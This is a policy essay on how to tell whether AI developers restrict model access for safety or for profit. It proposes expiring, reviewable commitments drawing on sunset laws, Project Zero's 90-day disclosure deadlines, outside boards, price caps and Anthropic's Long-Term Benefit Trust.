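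Evidence about a company's motive is useful only if the two motives would lead it to act differently. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a company is mainly protecting the public or mainly protecting its income. If either kind of company would hide a model's reasoning 90% of the time, seeing it do so leaves the odds at 50%. But suppose a company of the first kind would delay a profitable release 60% of the time, and one of the second kind only 10%. After such a delay, the chance that safety is the main motive becomes

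$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 86\%.$$

The percentages are invented, but they explain why the following questions concentrate on moments when safety and profit conflict.

| Question | What a safety purpose predicts | What a commercial purpose predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule bind when it costs money? | The company accepts delays and lost sales | The company finds an exception or rewrites the rule |
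| Does it lapse when the danger does? | The company ends it, even if it still brings in income | The company finds another reason to keep it |
| Does the company use the least restrictive means? | Restrictions cover dangerous uses and little else | Restrictions also cover harmless competitors |
| Who may check? | Outsiders see the evidence and can publish criticism | The company assesses itself |

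The most favourable evidence for the AI companies is that some of their safety decisions cost them money, as with OpenAI's delay of Astra in August 2026. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause nine months earlier, and in April it had clarified that it was still free to pause.

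A voluntary pause is in some ways better evidence of motive than an obligatory one, because Anthropic could have avoided it without breaking a promise. Its cost is not yet clear. The announcement covered general release, so the loss depends on how long the pause lasts and whether approved customers still get new models in the meantime. A company may also pause partly for its reputation, but that would be a much weaker explanation if Anthropic held back a finished model for months while competitors took its customers.

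It is too early to say whether most of these rules will end once the danger has passed. Vetting for Mythos continued after the model's price fell, but the hacking danger was still there. Hidden reasoning may provide an earlier test. Once people can download models as capable as one of OpenAI's older systems and read all their reasoning, revealing the older system's reasoning should do little harm. OpenAI would then need a different reason to keep it hidden, such as protecting training methods it still uses.

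A rule can also fail this test by lapsing while the danger remains. Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause when, by its own account, its models had become more capable and it could no longer make a strong argument that the biological risks were low. It argued that pausing alone would not reduce the danger. That may be true, but it depends on what competitors do, whereas the original promise was about Anthropic's own models.

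Less restrictive options were available in several cases. OpenAI could give vetted researchers the raw reasoning of its best models, as it had given partners early access to GPT-2. A distillation ban could exempt developers with good safeguards. A company may have practical reasons to reject such options, since vetting takes staff and developers may abuse exemptions. If it never explains why it rejected them, an observer should put more weight on the commercial motive. METR's table of redacted evidence is a narrower restriction, because the alternative was to publish nothing on those subjects.

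The last question affects the answers to all the others, because the companies hold most of the evidence. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, an outsider had to review a Risk Report only if a model was extremely capable and the report was significantly redacted. Anthropic also sets and grades its own safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met one goal almost three months early, by building an automated system to find weaknesses in its biological safeguards. Anthropic judged this by comparing the system's findings with those of outside testers it had paid to look for the same weaknesses. The comparison is sensible, but Anthropic chose it, ran it and announced the result.

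Outside review has still produced public disagreement. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on AI research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR's review depended on access that Anthropic granted voluntarily and could refuse next time.

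## Writing commitments that expire, reopen and keep their purpose

A safety rule that its author can easily change may disappear as soon as it becomes burdensome. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready, and it later dropped that promise simply by issuing a new version of its own policy. A rule that is hard to change may stay in force even if it was wrong from the start or circumstances have changed. ETSI kept its radio algorithms secret for more than 25 years, and near the end the chair of the responsible committee could not say why.

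One way to ease this conflict is to make a rule's purpose, such as giving defenders time to repair software, hard to change. The means, such as a list of approved customers, should end on a set date unless someone shows that they still serve that purpose. A company that wants to keep the list for another reason then has to rewrite the purpose publicly. In Mahoney and Thelen's terms, it has to use open displacement instead of quiet conversion.

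This works only if the purpose is narrow enough for people to tell when the company has achieved it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, says the company exists for the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Almost any release policy could fit that description. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) similarly said that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Each restriction therefore needs its own purpose.

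### Rules that end on a date

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless someone acts to renew it. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) describe heavy use of such clauses in emergency laws during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in terrorism laws that legislators wanted to keep under scrutiny. Some clauses end a law automatically, while others leave the outcome to the legislature, which may have to vote either to continue the law or to stop it. If the legislature doesn't vote, such a law stays in force unless it needed a vote to continue.

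In *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, the legal scholar Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) reports that most of the temporary laws he studied in the Knesset, Israel's parliament, had expired, although critics often assume that legislatures renew such laws out of habit. Temporary laws grew from about 3% of legislation in the first Knesset to 15% in the nineteenth.

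But a count like this treats a hunting permit the same as a state of emergency, and some of the most intrusive Israeli measures lasted. Kotler Hadari (2020), in *The political turmoil*, reports that the Knesset had extended the 1948 state of emergency every year since it was declared. In 2020 the Knesset let the security service track citizens' phones for 21 days to fight the pandemic, then extended the power into January 2021. Another temporary rule let security guards take their guns home. The responsible minister had extended it for five years on his own authority, and campaigners complained that nobody was collecting data on its effects.

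Bar-Siman-Tov said that some legislators supported temporary laws they would have opposed as permanent ones, then found it easy to renew them because they had approved them before. A sunset clause can therefore weaken scrutiny both when a law is first passed and when it comes up for renewal. He proposes adding an evaluation clause, which requires someone to measure the law's effects and report them before the renewal vote. At present, he said, legislators sometimes receive the data on the morning of the debate.

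American legal scholars disagree about whether sunset clauses help. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) accepts that they have political drawbacks but would make them the default in certain well-specified areas. Kysar (2011) doubts that they tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Her doubt seems right about a clause that contains only a date, because the date forces a decision without making anyone gather the evidence for it.

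An expiry date also has little effect unless something stops when it arrives. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) counts 1,447 authorisations of federal spending that had run out before the 2026 budget year. Congress still provided $494 billion connected with 512 of them. In the office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024*, 49% of the authorisations had expired at least a decade earlier, the oldest in 1980. These authorisations mostly guide the committees that grant money, and Congress has often waived the rules that would block unauthorised spending.

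American surveillance law is a more encouraging example. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the NSA collect foreign communications without a warrant, including those with Americans at the other end. In June 2026 a vote to extend it failed in the House of Representatives, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*, reported that the law was about to lapse for the first time. It did lapse, but existing court orders let the agencies keep collecting until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Senator Ron Wyden, who has long wanted a warrant requirement, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. The expiry date gave him leverage that a permanent law would not have. But just as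 court orders prolonged the surveillance, contracts could keep a restriction on AI access in place after the rule behind it expires.

Reviews can also become routine. Colorado passed one of the first broad sunset laws in 1976, putting state agencies under periodic review, and other states followed. In the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, the economist Ryan Quandt reports that adopting such laws was associated with 27% higher output per person within ten years. That is far too large to believe as the effect of reviewing agencies, and he says the estimate shrinks when he leaves out states without a good match for comparison. He gives a more useful explanation of why the gains faded after about five years: the early reviews eliminated the weakest agencies, and the remaining ones learned how to pass.

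More frequent reviews can partly make up for lax ones. Suppose the danger behind a rule has passed, but each review has only a 10% chance of ending it. With yearly reviews, the rule lasts about another ten years on average. With reviews every 90 days, it lasts about two and a half. The 90-day schedule would lose this advantage only if reviewers became about four times as lax, ending the rule just 2.5% of the time. But frequent reviews take more work, and tired reviewers may well become laxer.

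### Ninety days to fix a flaw

Software security has the best-measured rule of this kind. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, reports each flaw privately to the product's maker and gives it 90 days to release a fix. If the maker meets the deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise it publishes them at the deadline. The secrecy therefore expires even if the maker never replies.

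Google Project Zero (2019) explains, on a page it has kept up to date, that Google's researchers had previously let makers set the timetable for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. In February 2015 the team added a 14-day grace period for makers that commit to shipping a fix within it. The page gives totals for the project's whole life and for the years since that change, so subtracting one from the other gives the figures for the earlier period.

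| | Before 13 February 2015 | From then to 29 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws with a 90-day deadline | 204 | 1,927 |
| Fixed within 90 days | 169 (83%) | 1,629 (85%) |
| Fixed in the grace period | Did not exist | 238 (12%) |
| Published without a fix | 35 (17%) | 60 (3%) |

Makers fixed almost the same share within 90 days in both periods, so the grace period accounts for most of the fall in missed deadlines. It was a sensible change because some makers had a monthly update planned for two days after the deadline, and publishing before that update would have helped nobody. The grace period is short, has a stated condition, and does not let a maker keep asking for more time.

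Larger exceptions are rare. Google extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases. One of them, which took 216 days, involved Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in computer processors. The team lists all the extensions publicly, so outsiders could tell if they became common.

Project Zero has changed its methods several times while keeping its aim of getting fixes to users quickly. It introduced the 30-day wait after a fix in 2021. In July 2025 it began a trial of announcing that it has reported a flaw, without details, within about a week of the report. Willis (2025) explained that a fix protects people only once users install it, not while it is passing between companies. Companies further down the chain can prepare if they know a fix is coming. The log in *Reporting Transparency*, published by Google Project Zero, was still growing in November 2026. One entry records a flaw in Apple's macOS, reported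 on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

The evidence that deadlines speed up repairs is decent but not conclusive. One maker's response became 40% faster over seven years, and another began releasing updates twice as often, but Project Zero chose these examples itself. It also understands that some makers put its reports ahead of those without deadlines, so part of the gain may come from neglecting other flaws. Project Zero set deadlines for fewer than 200 flaws a year, while Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 in about eight weeks. Makers that almost always met the deadline at the old rate may not be able to at the new one.

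### Evidence that triggers a change

A rule can also change in response to an event rather than on a set date. If Project Zero finds that attackers are already using a flaw, the disclosure deadline falls from 90 days to seven. Everyone involved knows this in advance, so they don't have to negotiate the deadline during an attack.

Triggers work best when outsiders can see whether the event has occurred. Anthropic's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress later needed clarification, and most of the evidence was inside the company. For a model with hacking skills, a better trigger would be the appearance of a downloadable model that does about as well on agreed tests, because anyone with enough hardware could check.

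Even a public test can mislead. A developer may tune its model to the test, or the test may become so easy that every model passes. Dangers that nobody thought to measure will not trigger anything. A trigger is therefore safer if it brings a review forward than if it decides the review's result. Setting a fixed date for the review ensures that it happens even if the trigger never fires.

### Boards and auditors outside the company

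A developer could let an outside board decide who gets early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a Stanford University report, noted that the effects of a specific system used by specific people are easier to think through than those of a general model that people could adapt to countless purposes. This favours a board that considers applications for access, since a hospital security team's request to use a model to test its own network is much easier to judge than the model as a whole.

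Such boards have little track record in AI. The appeals panel for cryptography papers in the 1980s could only advise, and the NSA helped choose its members. A board for AI access would need more power and more independence from the interested parties.

The board would also need a way to handle a large volume of applications. If 1,000 organisations apply and all five members spend an hour on each application, the reviews will take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. Staff could handle routine applications under criteria set by the board, while the members hear appeals and check a sample of the staff's decisions. The board would then decide fewer applications itself, but applicants would not have to wait months for an answer.

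An auditor has the narrower job of checking the evidence that others use to make decisions. Bommasani and colleagues wanted much more rigorous testing and auditing for models in use than for research models. METR's reviews of Anthropic show how useful outside access can be, and how much it depends on what the company agrees to. An auditor would be harder to exclude after an unwelcome report if the board appointed it under a contract that stated in advance what it could publish.

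### Taking the profit out of a restriction

A developer will find it easier to end a restriction that earns it nothing. OpenAI had no revenue to lose when it published GPT-2, but developers that sell vetted access have an interest in keeping access restricted.

Capping the price of the vetted version removes much of that interest. Where the public and vetted versions are the same underlying model, as with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the public price is a convenient basis for the cap. Suppose a bank's use would cost $100,000 at the public price, and vetting the bank costs $2,000. If the developer may add only the cost of vetting, the bank pays $102,000. If the developer could charge $150,000 instead, it would earn an extra $48,000 from the restriction, which would give it a reason to want the restriction renewed.

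The limit would also make the developer's motives easier to judge. If a laboratory earns no extra profit from control but still keeps a restriction, it probably has another reason, and that reason is more likely to be safety.

Companies could get around a price limit by assigning general expenses to vetting or by requiring approved customers to buy cloud computing as well. Early access also brings publicity and close relationships with large buyers, which no price rule can remove. A limit that is too strict might discourage developers from building tools for defenders. The ceiling reduces this problem by letting developers earn their usual margin on the model.

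### Who can change Anthropic's trust

Ownership can protect a purpose for longer than a policy document can, if the people who would benefit from changing that purpose do not control amendments. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the main experiment of this kind in AI. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Anthropic) describes five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and whose power to choose directors would grow until they chose most of the board. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the company's outside lawyers presented the trust as a novel arrangement to help Anthropic develop AI safely and responsibly.

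The trust does this through a single share with special voting rights. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that this share has no expiry date. Another special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. It disappears once the company that holds it has included fewer than three founders for 90 days, a trigger that is easy to check.

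The trust's position is weaker than its control of the board suggests. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* collects statements from the company and its lawyers that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that described Anthropic's structure as better than OpenAI's but noted that investors could terminate the arrangement.

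In October the blogger loops (2026) searched Anthropic's certificate of incorporation for this power and did not find it. The trust's share could be converted into an ordinary one only with the trust's consent. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. After Anthropic filed its prospectus later that month, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

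Some kind of override is justifiable because the trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so without one nobody could correct a trust that had strayed from its purpose. But founders and employees have a great deal of money at stake, and they are most likely to want an amendment when the trust is doing something expensive. They might not have to use the power, since trustees who know about it may avoid a confrontation. Publishing the trust agreement and requiring 90 days' public notice of any amendment would preserve the override and make it harder to use quietly.

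The trust is also limited by who sits on the board and who the trustees are. In early October it could elect four of the seven directors but had filled only three of those seats. It had therefore chosen half of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. The four trustees in late October were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They may be very good at choosing directors, but deciding every three months whether a hacking model is still dangerous is a different job.

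### Let the default follow reversibility

Every expiring rule needs a default outcome in case nobody makes a decision. Restrictions on hosted use should usually lapse by default, because the developer still has the model and can restore them if problems arise. Weights should stay private until someone decides to publish them, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that opening a restricted skill to everyone brings a benefit of 1 a day if it is harmless and a loss of 5 a day if it is dangerous. Let $p$ be the probability that it is dangerous. With hosted access, the developer notices the trouble after 10 days and closes the service, so a mistake costs 50. A correct decision brings 90 over a 90-day term. Opening hosted access is worthwhile when

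$$90(1-p) > 50p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < 64\%.$$

Published weights keep producing the benefit or the loss every day, so publishing them is worthwhile only when

$$1-p > 5p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < 17\%.$$

The difference depends on monitoring. If the developer needed all 90 days to notice the harm from hosted access, the loss would be 450 and the threshold would also fall to 17%. A developer that does not monitor how people use its model cannot justify letting a restriction lapse by saying that the restriction could always be restored.

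Temporary access can also cause permanent harm. Bar-Siman-Tov illustrates this with an imaginary temporary law that punishes thieves by cutting off a hand, an injury that remains after the law expires. A few days of open access to a model that could help someone start an epidemic might be enough for a disaster, so a restriction on such a model should continue until someone decides to end it. The damage from hacking can usually be repaired, though an attack on a hospital may cause harm that can't be.

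Project Zero seems to break this principle, since by default it publishes details of flaws that it can never take back. But the product's maker can make those details nearly harmless by fixing the flaw, while published weights have no equivalent fix. Attackers may also find the flaw anyway, and a single flaw is usually only one part of a working attack.

When weights are private by default, the seller profits from never reconsidering, so the chance of reopening, $q$ in the earlier example, may be close to zero. An outside body should therefore decide, on a fixed timetable, whether the danger still justifies withholding the weights. It probably could not force a company to give away a valuable model, but it could announce that the safety reason no longer applied. The company would then have to defend its decision on commercial grounds.

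### A model rule for vetted access

The following draft combines these tools for a hosted model that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems.

1. **Purpose.** The developer restricts this skill only to give defenders time to repair software before attackers can use an equally capable model. Changing this clause takes four of the board's five votes and 90 days' public notice.
2. **Term.** The restriction ends after 90 days, or sooner if the developer chooses. All customers can then use the skill, with the developer's normal monitoring, but the weights stay private. A new model with much the same skill does not restart the clock.
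3. **Evidence.** By day 60 the developer reports how the model compares with those that anyone can use or download, what share of the reported flaws software makers have fixed, what misuse it has seen and how many defenders it has turned away. An auditor chosen by the board checks the report.
4. **Decision.** Five people with no financial interest in any AI developer vote by day 80. Three votes renew the restriction for up to 90 days. If the board needs more time, it may take one extension of 14 days.
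5. **Price.** Approved customers pay the public price plus the audited cost of vetting them. If there is no public version, they pay what it costs to run the model and vet them.
6. **Log.** Within a week of starting, the developer publishes the date on which the restriction will end. It later publishes the number of applications and refusals, with reasons, and the board publishes its votes and any exceptions.

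The last sentence of the second clause prevents a developer from starting a new 90-day term by releasing a model under a new name. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and had replaced it with Mythos 5 by June. Without that sentence, a developer that released models quickly enough would never face a renewal.

Suppose the danger fades because makers have repaired most of the flaws that the model can find by day 60, and the auditor confirms it. If the board does not renew the restriction, or fails to meet, the skill becomes available to everyone on day 90. The developer may want to keep its list to reassure its lawyers, but it would have to either persuade four board members to change the purpose or admit that it was breaking the rule. Because of the price clause, it loses little income by giving up the list.

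To keep the restriction, the developer has to prove every 90 days that the danger persists. Suppose that by day 60 makers have repaired 40% of the flaws, and no downloadable model comes close to matching the restricted one. The board would have good reason to renew. But if the figure was only 41% at the next review, the board should ask what the restriction was achieving, since delay helps only if makers use it to repair flaws. The board might then renew for a shorter period, on condition that the developer gave access to more of the people who repair software.

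The outcome is less obvious if a competitor releases first. Suppose another company publishes the weights of a model with similar general abilities on day 30. Any board member could call a vote within seven days, much as Project Zero shortens its deadline when attackers are already using a flaw. The auditor would first test whether the new model was as good at hacking. If it was, the restriction would mostly keep the tool from defenders, and the board should end it. If the competitor offered only a hosted model with strong safeguards, attackers would gain much less, and the restriction could continue. In either case, the developer's own weights would stay private until the board reviewed them separately.

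If the rule had applied to Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026, the board would have had to make its first decision by 6 July. By then the partners had found thousands of flaws, and OpenAI's nearest equivalent was also available only to approved defenders, so the board would probably have renewed the limits on access. Its second decision, due by 4 October, would have come after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and would have depended on tests of how well that model could hack. Anthropic might have made the same choices without a board, but with one, the public would have known when to expect them and what evidence they rested on.

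### Objections

The 90-day term is a maximum, so it would not have delayed OpenAI, which broadened access to GPT-5.6 after 12 days, or Google, which opened Argon after 13. Some people will still object that 90 days is too long, because a legitimate defender who is refused on the first day could suffer an attack long before the first review. A fast appeal for rejected applicants would help, but the delay is still a drawback, and it could be much longer for weights, which stay private until the board acts.

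A more serious worry is that the board could end up serving the people it is supposed to check. Few people understand both hacking and advanced AI, and many of them work for developers or hope to. Approved security companies would lobby for renewal because their status gives them an advantage. Officials might also pressure the board. Fixed terms, funding from a levy on several developers and a ban on taking industry jobs soon afterwards would reduce these pressures but not remove them. Outsiders could at least see from the log if the board had renewed a restriction eight times for the same reason. A captured board might still be worse than none, because its approval would make a restriction imposed for commercial reasons look like an independent judgment.

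Competitors may also refuse to adopt the rule. A developer that accepts outside decisions and limits its prices could lose money to one that does neither. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that competition from open Chinese models might lead American companies to rethink their guardrails. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept embedded outside evaluators but would not slow development unless the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic decided to pause the general release of advanced models, which suggests that it will sometimes act alone. But it can end the pause at any time, so the pause is a smaller commitment than this rule.

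Project Zero imposed its deadline without waiting for other security teams to agree. But it had power over software makers because it knew about flaws in their products, and an AI developer has no similar power over its competitors. The model rule reduces the disadvantage of acting alone by letting the restriction end once a competitor has made it pointless. Large customers or governments could reduce that disadvantage further by preferring developers that accept the rule, as the American government now does with DNA companies that screen their orders. Without such support, a developer is most likely to adopt the clauses that restrict it least, probably the expiry date and the public log, and to resist the outside vote and the limit on price.
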